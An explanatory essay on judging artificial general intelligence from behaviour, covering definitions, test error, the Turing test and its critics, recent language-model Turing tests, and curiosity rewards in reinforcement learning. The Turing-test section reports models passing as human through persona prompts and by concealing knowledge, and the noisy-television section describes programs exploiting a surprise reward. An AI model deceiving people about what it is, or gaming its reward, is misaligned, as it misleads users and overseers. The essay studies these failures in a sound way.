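# Recognising artificial general intelligence from behaviour, and the risk of declaring it too early

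## What would it mean to recognise general intelligence from behaviour?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or sort photographs. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), gives Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an example of this narrowing.

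Someone trying to judge whether a system is an AGI can see only its behaviour, such as answers, moves in a game, computer code and remarks in a conversation. They have to infer general ability from a finite sample of that behaviour, and "whatever a human mind can do" covers far more tasks than anyone could set.

The small sample of problems in a test can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next) might do well on those problems, but its score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Generalising from one kind of sum to another is a much smaller inference than a verdict of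 general intelligence, which extends results from a few hundred test items to nearly every field of thought.

Most proposals accept the difficulty and stick to behavioural tests, which judge a system only by what it does. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for the machine's effects on the world.

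### Three ways to define AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". An attraction of this definition is that people already measure the value of work. But Morris and colleagues point out that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. Its ability would then not show up in economic figures.

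In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize instead defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. ARC Prize publishes puzzle tests for AI systems, based on ideas from the researcher François Chollet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's 2019 argument that a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, measures skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. If he is right, a long list of accomplishments proves little unless we know how much training went into each.

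The third approach separates generality from performance, which everyday talk of "intelligence" treats as one thing. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks a system can do to a given standard, and performance as how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. They grade performance from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled human, through "competent", at least the level of the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". They graded AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. A system can therefore be general and weak. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), similarly describes the first large language models as barely articulate yet general, and a pocket calculator as superhuman yet narrow.

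Researchers disagree about how weak a system can be and still count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliability is not enough. They would place such a system at the bottom of their scale, and OpenAI's threshold near the top, at the level of the best one per cent of skilled adults. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they check with a battery of cognitive tests.

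Generality may need finer grades. Morris and colleagues sort systems only into "narrow" and "general". The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection to this from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into five levels.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on whether we judge it by how well it performs or by how efficiently it learns. Suppose a company builds a system that works at a computer without supervision. It keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software and plans advertising campaigns, and it does most such jobs better than most professionals. It reached that standard by training on an enormous number of examples. When given a card game that nobody has played before, it needs ten thousand hands to play as well as a teenager does after twenty.

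The system has a strong case under OpenAI's definition, at least if desk work makes up most of the work that counts. It fails ARC Prize's definition because it doesn't learn the card game as fast as a person would. Morris and colleagues would probably grade it competent or better, since their grades depend on performance over most cognitive tasks rather than all of them. That grade is open to dispute, because they also treat the ability to learn new tasks as a precondition of generality. A second system might learn card games, and everything else, as fast as a person but start with no professional knowledge. It would meet ARC Prize's definition but fall short of OpenAI's until somebody had taught it subjects such as bookkeeping and law.

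Two people could watch either version for a month, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether it was an AGI. An announcement that AGI has arrived therefore carries little information without a definition, test or threshold. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president gave none of these when they said in September 2026 that they thought AGI had arrived. Graded scales help somewhat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge such claims, favours the levels scheme on this point because several grades are harder to shift after the event than a single threshold.

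The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against trying to measure general intelligence as a single quantity. It is a weaker argument against definitions that require only breadth. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention, and they expect the resulting profiles to be uneven.

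### Two kinds of error

Once an observer has fixed a definition, there are two ways to get the verdict wrong.

| | Verdict: generally intelligent | Verdict: not generally intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has general intelligence** | True positive | False negative: the observer misses a real ability |
| **The system lacks general intelligence** | False positive: the observer declares success too early | True negative |

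Raising a test's pass mark reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a better test.

The rarity of AGI also matters, because even quite a good test can produce mostly false alarms when AGI is rare or absent. If ten of a hundred systems are generally intelligent, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for either kind, it passes nine of the ten general systems and nine of the other ninety, so half of the passes are wrong. If only one of the hundred were generally intelligent, more than 90% of the passes would be wrong.

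A similar calculation shows how much evidence a sign such as curiosity provides. It divides how often the sign appears in systems with general intelligence by how often it appears in systems without it. If nine in ten systems with general intelligence ask questions unprompted, but six in ten other systems do too, an observer who sees such questions should multiply the odds of general intelligence by only 1.5. If every system asked them, the questions would provide no evidence, however impressive they sounded.

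False negatives get less attention. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that critics of AI scrutinise the machine's performance closely but hardly examine the human performance they compare it with. Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine against an inflated view of human ability. Critics can easily make this mistake with AGI if they treat outperforming humans at most kinds of paid work as the minimum for general intelligence, since no individual person meets that standard.

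### What a test measures, and what a system can do

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that AI benchmarks measure abstract qualities indirectly and that these qualities have no definite unit. Unlike a ruler, a benchmark therefore needs an argument that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. They call an unobservable trait that a test is supposed to measure a construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits Cronbach and Meehl with formalising construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

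A learner driver, for example, can pass the written theory exam by memorising the book of questions, without ever having sat in a car. The exam measures memory for the rules of the road, perhaps rather well, but it would have poor construct validity as a test of driving.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. *The Benchmark Trap* cites these findings and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless, which is a stronger conclusion than the findings support. A benchmark may still measure the right thing even if its designers never argued for its validity, though nobody has shown that it does.

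An observer who uses a trait such as curiosity as a sign of general intelligence has to defend two claims. Someone who counts how many unfamiliar rooms a program enters in a video game, for example, has to show that the count measures curiosity and that curiosity indicates general intelligence. Either claim can be false even if the other is true.

Even a valid test shows only what a system does on one occasion. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance, what a system does on that occasion, from competence, what it is able to do. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has merely slipped. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives this example and another about infants. Infants know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating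 without support than at one resting on a surface, apparently because the floating object violates their expectations. Yet they drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know this, because they have poor control of their hands.

Testers can check whether an obstacle caused a failure by removing it and testing again, and sometimes the failure remains. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they also lack the right vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made the case for a real gap in competence much stronger. Firestone wrote mainly about programs that classify images, which often have to choose from a fixed list of labels where a person could say anything, but the distinction between performance and competence applies to any machine. A test gives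 a false negative when some constraint hides a machine's competence, and a false positive when a machine performs as a person would for quite different reasons, without the competence that the same performance would indicate in a person.

### Why curiosity, questions and goals

People judged intelligence from behaviour long before they had machines to judge, and they have settled ideas about what to look for. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, asked residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to list behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent person, then had 30 residents rate 156 such behaviours on a nine-point scale. The 40 highest-rated behaviours included "is inquisitive", "is inquisitive at an early age", "seeks out information, especially details" and "is motivated by goals".

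Thirty people in one American city are a small sample, and Sternberg notes that other cultures picture intelligence quite differently. Still, the picture had some validity for the people who held it, since adults whose self-descriptions came closer to the ideal tended to do better on a non-verbal intelligence test, with a correlation of 0.48. The same may not hold for machines. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with a given score on a human exam may not be able to do what a person with that score can do, and the warning applies equally to signs of intelligence that nobody scores. The forty behaviours include a good vocabulary, a huge store of information and the ability to converse on almost any topic. Language models had all three by 2023, when Morris and colleagues still put them at the lowest grade for most tasks.

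Adults look for curiosity especially in children. *Uncertain world*, a study of how children handle uncertainty, uses a questionnaire in which parents rate how often each of ten statements is true of their child, from "almost never" to "almost always". One statement is that the child is bothered by not understanding something and tries to make sense of it. Teachers rate more curious children higher in motivation, attention and persistence, according to *Development and Testing of the Curiosity in Classrooms Framework and Coding Protocol*. An adult who has spent years judging children this way will probably judge a machine the same way.

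These signs are also appealing because, unlike exam results, they seem to come from the system itself. In an exam, the examiner chooses the task, the format and when to stop. *Intelligence in the Wild*, from the Harvard research group Project Zero, points out that in everyday life no carefully framed test tells people which intellectual task to attempt, so much depends on dispositions such as curiosity, open-mindedness and scepticism. Someone who asks an unprompted question or pursues a goal that nobody assigned has done part of the examiner's work, and memorised answers don't seem to help with that. Some developers want this trait for its own sake. In *What kind of AGI do we want*, GoodAI hopes for machines that look for problems as well as solving the ones they are given.

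The appearance of independence may be misleading. A programmer can write a reward for novelty into a system, and the text that developers use to train language models is full of other people's questions. So it is unclear whether curiosity, question-asking and the pursuit of goals identify general intelligence, or whether each can occur without it and be absent where it is present. Since the 1950s, well-informed people have repeatedly announced that machines had reached general intelligence or were about to. Why do they declare success so early?

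## Can outward behaviour settle the question in principle?

People may announce AGI too early because they used a poor test, or used a good one carelessly. But if a machine could behave exactly as an intelligent one would without being intelligent, even a perfect behavioural test would sometimes give a false positive. Philosophers have argued about this possibility since 1950, mostly by debating the Turing test.

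### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. People now call this version the Turing test.

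Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with one that people can settle by playing the game. He thought it would be absurd to answer the original question by studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because that would turn it into an opinion poll.

The game has other advantages. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, which have nothing to do with thought, and questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the player declines) and a sum. The player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't remark on the mistake, but one would expect it from a machine trying to pass for a person.

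Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks in a way that doesn't resemble human thought. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. He was therefore claiming that success is good evidence of thought, while allowing that a thinking machine might fail.

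Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of imitation games with language models, points out that these figures belong to a forecast separate from the test. Readers sometimes take them for its pass mark.

### Block's lookup table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses two comparisons to explain why philosophers disagree about the test. Some think intelligence is like a cold. A boy can cough and stay in bed without having one, because a cold requires a germ as well as symptoms. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. Someone who chats in perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking it, because being fluent just means being able to speak that way.

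In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that intelligence depends on the internal process that produces behaviour, not on behaviour alone. He first strengthens the behavioural test so that his objection won't depend on its incidental faults. Human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or gullibly accept a stupid one, so Block removes the judge and supposes that we can define a "sensible" reply. One good conversation might be luck, so he requires the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person, or a machine that has decided to act stupid, can have this capacity without showing it. The strengthened test treats this capacity as the definition of intelligence, at least in conversation.

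Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. A typist can produce only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers with enormous resources goes through them all and keeps every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the character consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say.

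The interrogator types a remark. The machine finds all the stored conversations that open with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that open with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It continues until the hour is up.

Every reply makes sense, but the machine produces it only by matching strings of text. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose games look brilliant until we learn the method.

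Block rejects the objection that programmers supply the intelligence of every machine. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could give answers that nobody had thought of, and its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. He also doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain, because Martians who processed information quite differently from us could be intelligent. His argument needs only one kind of process that clearly isn't intelligence, and looking up every reply is one.

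How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's definition and the grades proposed by Morris and colleagues concern what a system can do. A big enough lookup table could satisfy them, and someone who cares only about a machine's economic effects might accept it as an AGI. But even that person would have to infer what the system can do from a sample of its replies.

### Could the table exist?

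A 300-word conversation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10,000^300, or 10^1200, possible strings. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store an entire conversation, the full list would need 10^1120 universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out, but too many would remain. Shieber uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word, which makes each word about as hard to predict from the preceding ones as the results of five coin tosses. That gives about 2^1500, or 10^450, plausible strings of 300 words. The programmers could also store a single reply to each remark instead of every sensible conversation. If the two parties spoke equally, that would roughly halve the exponent, but the table would still not fit in the universe.

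Block anticipated this objection and made his own estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without knowing what life is. In the same way, an unintelligent machine that meets a definition of intelligence refutes the definition, even if nobody could build the machine.

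Shieber accepts this as a point of logic, then asks how much a pass would show about machines that could actually exist. His answer has two parts.

He first considers inferring a general capacity from a sample of conversations. If someone throws darts at random at a board and three quarters of them land on red, the board is probably mostly red, and the more darts they throw, the surer they can be. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of questions, and a judge picks k sequences at random. The probability that the machine responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

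The other part concerns memorisation. A machine that relies on a table needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so any limit on storage also limits how long it can converse. Shieber takes the capacity of the whole universe as the limit. He assumes that each cube of space 10^−35 metres wide can hold one bit, since storing information more densely would create a black hole. That gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The universe he considers has a volume of at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. A table of that size would run out after about 670 bits of conversation. At five bits per word, this is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, 800 words would be enough to expose the machine.

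Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at sixteen bits each come to about 6.5 trillion bits. By the same arithmetic, a lookup table of that size would fail after about nine words of free conversation, so language models can't be looking up whole conversations.

This rules out only one way of passing without intelligence. Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument, but that another argument against the test might succeed. Block suggests one possibility, a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks. About two years after ChatGPT's release, François Chollet told Communications of the ACM for *Beyond Turing* that language models were "100% about memorization", meaning that they had absorbed patterns from huge amounts of data and could not adapt to new situations. A stored pattern can fit millions of different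 questions, so it takes far less space than a table. Counting possible conversations therefore can't show whether Chollet was right. Testers need problems that differ from anything in the training data.

Shieber's calculation also assumes that the judge chooses questions freely and that the machine's builders can't foresee them. The judge knows whether this is so, but someone who reads the transcript later does not. A salesman could give what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", asking only the questions that a program handles well, and the transcript would look just as impressive as an honest one. For the same reason, conversations that a company chooses to publish are much weaker evidence than those that outsiders conduct themselves.

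Block is right that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, not intelligence itself. To judge how strong that evidence is, we need to know something about how machines can work. Shieber excluded the lookup table by assuming only a limit on storage, which nobody seriously disputes, but we would need to know much more to exclude a clever mixture of patterns and tricks.

### Understanding and bodies

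John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) presents the Chinese Room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble replies from symbols that mean nothing to him. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but without understanding the Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

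Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. It applies to any machine that works purely by running a program, including one that learns and solves new problems, whereas Block objects to a machine that merely looks up its answers. Block comes closer to Searle's view near the end of his paper, where he doubts that a computer simulating a person's psychology would itself be thinking. Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far.

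Searle's Chinese Room argument has little bearing on whether a machine has general ability. If the room could learn any subject and solve any problem that a person can, it would have the breadth of ability that most definitions of AGI require, whether or not it understood or felt anything. Understanding and consciousness may matter a great deal for other reasons, such as how we ought to treat a machine.

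The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought Turing had left out too much of what people can do. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) he argued for a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in how it deals with objects and people as well as in what it writes. Harnad was worried about how words get their meaning. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one meaningless symbol to another. A robot that can see and pick up an apple has a connection between the word "apple" and apples.

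Block's argument also applies to Harnad's extended test. He imagines Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. This table would be vastly larger than the one for conversation, which makes Shieber's reply even stronger. But using Harnad's test to recognise AGI would produce many more false negatives, because a system that could master every intellectual subject would fail if it had no hands. Turing excluded the body to avoid this kind of result, remarking that he didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions.

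### What happened when people ran the test

For many years the best-known attempt to run the Turing test was the Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which programs tried to fool human judges. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers never awarded the grand prize and ended the competition in 2020. The AI researcher Andrew Ng says in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the competition showed a program needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than it needed intelligence.

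Language models did much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. Judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time, and real people as human only 67 per cent of the time. This two-party version is easier for a machine than Turing's, because the judge has no human to compare it with and may call every partner human.

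In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the three-party design. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

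Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o with the basic prompt and ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out a keyword such as "father" and returns a stock reply about it.

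The win rate is the share of games in which the judge identified the machine as the human, so random guessing would produce a win rate of 50 per cent.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
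| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. With the basic prompt, its win rate fell by half, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The same GPT-4.5 model was tested with and without the persona prompt, which taught it no mathematics or science, so a test of general ability should have given similar results. Instead, the prompt's description of a shy young person doubled the score. GPT-4's success rate had likewise varied with the prompt in 2023, from 6 to 50 per cent. GPT-4o's result also counts against treating the test as a measure of intelligence, since GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs but scored no higher than a keyword program from the 1960s. Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the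 test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

The judges' methods help to explain why. In the journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. To justify their verdicts, judges most often cited a player's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went. They were among their most accurate when they cited a player's ignorance of something any AI would know. A machine can therefore do better by hiding what it knows, like Turing's imaginary player who gives the wrong answer to a sum.

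Still, the low scores with the basic prompt may reveal a weakness. Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. Deciding which character would convince a stranger requires some insight into people, and the researchers supplied it by choosing the persona, after trying five prompts on seven models. They deserve some of the credit for the 73 per cent, much as Block's programmers deserve the credit for Aunt Bertha's puns, although GPT-4.5 did compose its own replies. But the win rates also fit another explanation, that the model could have invented a good persona and didn't because its developers had trained it to sound like a helpful assistant.

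UC San Diego reports that models also passed in longer conversations. In a further experiment, Jones and Bergen had 205 people play 396 fifteen-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The median conversation had 22 messages. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in a three-party test at the University of Helsinki where 83 per cent of participants used language models at least monthly. Familiarity with chatbots did not consistently help the judges in San Diego either.

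The choice of questions may matter more. The undergraduates asked more about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers did, and they identified the machines more often. Their choice of questions may not be the reason, because they did better with almost every kind of question and shared a campus with the human players. Judges in both groups were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the other player to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. These judges were far from Shieber's ideal questioner, who draws at random from everything anyone could ask.

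Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people who agree that language models have passed the Turing test still disagree about whether the models are intelligent. Ng would keep the test's free questioning but drop the imitation. In his proposed "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work at a computer and doesn't reveal it in advance. The machine might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. It passes if it works as well as a skilled person. Slang and spelling mistakes would no longer help a machine pass, and its developers could not prepare for the particular task. But a machine would have to pass many such tests, in very different jobs, before anyone could infer that its ability was general.

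## Is curiosity a sign of general intelligence?

The judges in Turing's and Ng's tests both decide what the machine should do next. An observer could instead set no task and watch whether the machine looks for things to learn, which we would call curiosity in a person. *Metacognition of curiosity* defines curiosity as a desire for information that brings no immediate tangible benefit, such as money or food. By that definition, a hiker who checks tomorrow's forecast to stay dry isn't acting out of curiosity, but she is if she then spends an hour reading about how hail forms.

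*Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* uses a broader definition of curiosity, which counts any drive to gain information and could include an ape's search for hidden food. The narrower definition suits machines better because it excludes programs that gather information to finish an assigned job. A behavioural test of curiosity should therefore look for information-seeking that no outside reward depends on.

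### Curiosity in children and animals

Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *To know or not to know?* that people can remember information that is useless now and recall it later, when it may matter. Curiosity also seems to steer attention towards things worth learning. According to *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, infants and children attend most to sequences of intermediate complexity, and adults are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately unsure of the answer. Macaques show a similar preference. An observer learns nothing from a very simple pattern and may find a very complex one too hard to learn.

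Within a species, more curious individuals may be more capable. *Chimpanzees and children* cites a finding that more curious orangutans are more likely to learn to solve problems. But it also reports that young apes are more curious about objects than older ones are, so curiosity is a poor guide to how much an ape can already do.

The link between curiosity and general intelligence looks weaker across species. *Curiosity in zebrafish (Danio rerio)?* lists recent studies of curiosity in honeybees, tortoises, penguins, sheep and kangaroos, none of which has nearly the breadth of human intellectual ability. Perhaps these animals have only a simpler kind of curiosity. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's distinction between perceptual curiosity, the pursuit of novelty, and epistemic curiosity, the pursuit of information for its own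 sake. Epistemic curiosity sounds more like what drives a scientist. But a parrot that turns over a strange object might want to know how it works or might just like new things, and its behaviour looks much the same either way, though with a program we can also read the code.

### A program with a reward for surprise

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. This works badly when rewards are rare. A program that presses buttons at random may never reach the end of a maze, and so never learn that there is a reward there. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the program gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning.

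Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a well-known example, the intrinsic curiosity module. At each moment in a video game, it does the following:

1. It encodes the current screen as a list of 288 numbers.
2. It takes this list and the action the program has chosen, and predicts the list for the next screen.
3. The program acts, and the module encodes the screen that actually appears.
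4. It compares the two lists and pays a reward proportional to the squared difference between them.
5. It adjusts its predictor so that the same prediction will be more accurate next time.

The formula for the reward is

r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the new situation, φ(s′) is its encoding, φ̂(s′) is the predicted encoding and η is a positive number that sets the size of the reward. The double bars mean the length of the difference between the lists, so the formula squares the error in each number and adds up the results.

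Suppose the lists had only two numbers and η were 1. When the program first opens a door, the module predicts (0.5, 0.2), but the encoding of the room behind the door is (0.9, 0.5). The errors are 0.4 and 0.3, their squares add up to 0.25, and the reward is half that, 0.125. After the program has opened the door many times, the errors might shrink to 0.04 and 0.03. The reward would then be 0.00125, a hundredth of what it was, and the program would get more reward by looking for another door.

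The encoding matters as much as the reward. If the module had to predict every pixel on the screen, it would keep making errors on leaves moving in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to work out from two successive screens what action the program had taken. This task does not require the encoder to track the leaves, because their movement does not help identify the action.

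In a maze from the game Doom, the only outside reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, a program with the curiosity module learned to reach the vest every time, while the same learning algorithm without the module never did. In Super Mario Bros., the program received no outside reward but still learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, because dying would have stopped it from seeing new parts of the game.

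The program could only play Mario, but someone watching that game without knowing the code might well say that the player wanted to find out what came next. The rule behind this apparent curiosity fits in one line of code, and developers can add such a rule to many kinds of learning program, however narrow. Treating curiosity alone as proof of general intelligence would therefore produce many false positives.

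### The noisy television

A reward for surprise has a well-known flaw. Pathak and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, with the example of a program that faces a television showing white noise. Nobody can predict the next pattern of dots, so the prediction error stays high and the program can collect its reward indefinitely by staying where it is.

The intrinsic curiosity module resists some versions of this trap. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40 per cent of the screen with white noise, their program still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted individual pixels did much worse. But the noise had nothing to do with the program's actions, so the encoder could leave it out. *CIG* (2026) describes a harder trap, in which one of the program's actions works like a remote control, changing the picture to one the program can't predict. Because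 this change results from the program's own action, training encourages the encoder to represent it.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. The second learns to produce the same list from the same image, and its error is the agent's reward. The error is small for images like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. Because the method doesn't predict the future, a coin toss soon earns little reward, as both outcomes are familiar. A screen that keeps showing new random images remains a problem.

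*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment in a maze of four rooms. In one room, the program's observations included a random number that changed at every step. A program using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as one using another method. It also encountered 91 per cent of possible situations, compared with 36 per cent for the other program. An observer who measured curiosity by counting new situations would have rated it far more curious, although many of those situations differed only in the random number.

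Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. If the error in a new corridor falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and then to 0.07, the rewards are 0.08 and 0.05, and they approach zero as the program learns the corridor. In front of the television, the error stays around 0.20, so the reward is about zero from the start. Rewarding learning progress also fits the preference of infants and macaques for moderate uncertainty, where learning tends to be fastest.

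Progress is harder to measure than error because the program has to use noisy results to estimate how much its predictions are improving. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes one, but still describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) reports another approach, which rewards the variance of prediction errors and can help programs explore random environments.

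### What language models say about their curiosity

A language model can sound curious without any of these mechanisms, because its training text contains many examples of people being curious. Researchers have tried to measure its curiosity by asking it about itself and by watching what it does.

In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a questionnaire designed for people, with 24 statements to rate from 1 to 7. The models generally rated themselves higher than people do on appetite for knowledge. On enthusiasm for new knowledge and experiences, GPT-4o averaged 6.58, compared with 5.03 for people, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 7 every time. Most models rated themselves lower than people do on thrill-seeking, and all rated themselves lower on coping with stress.

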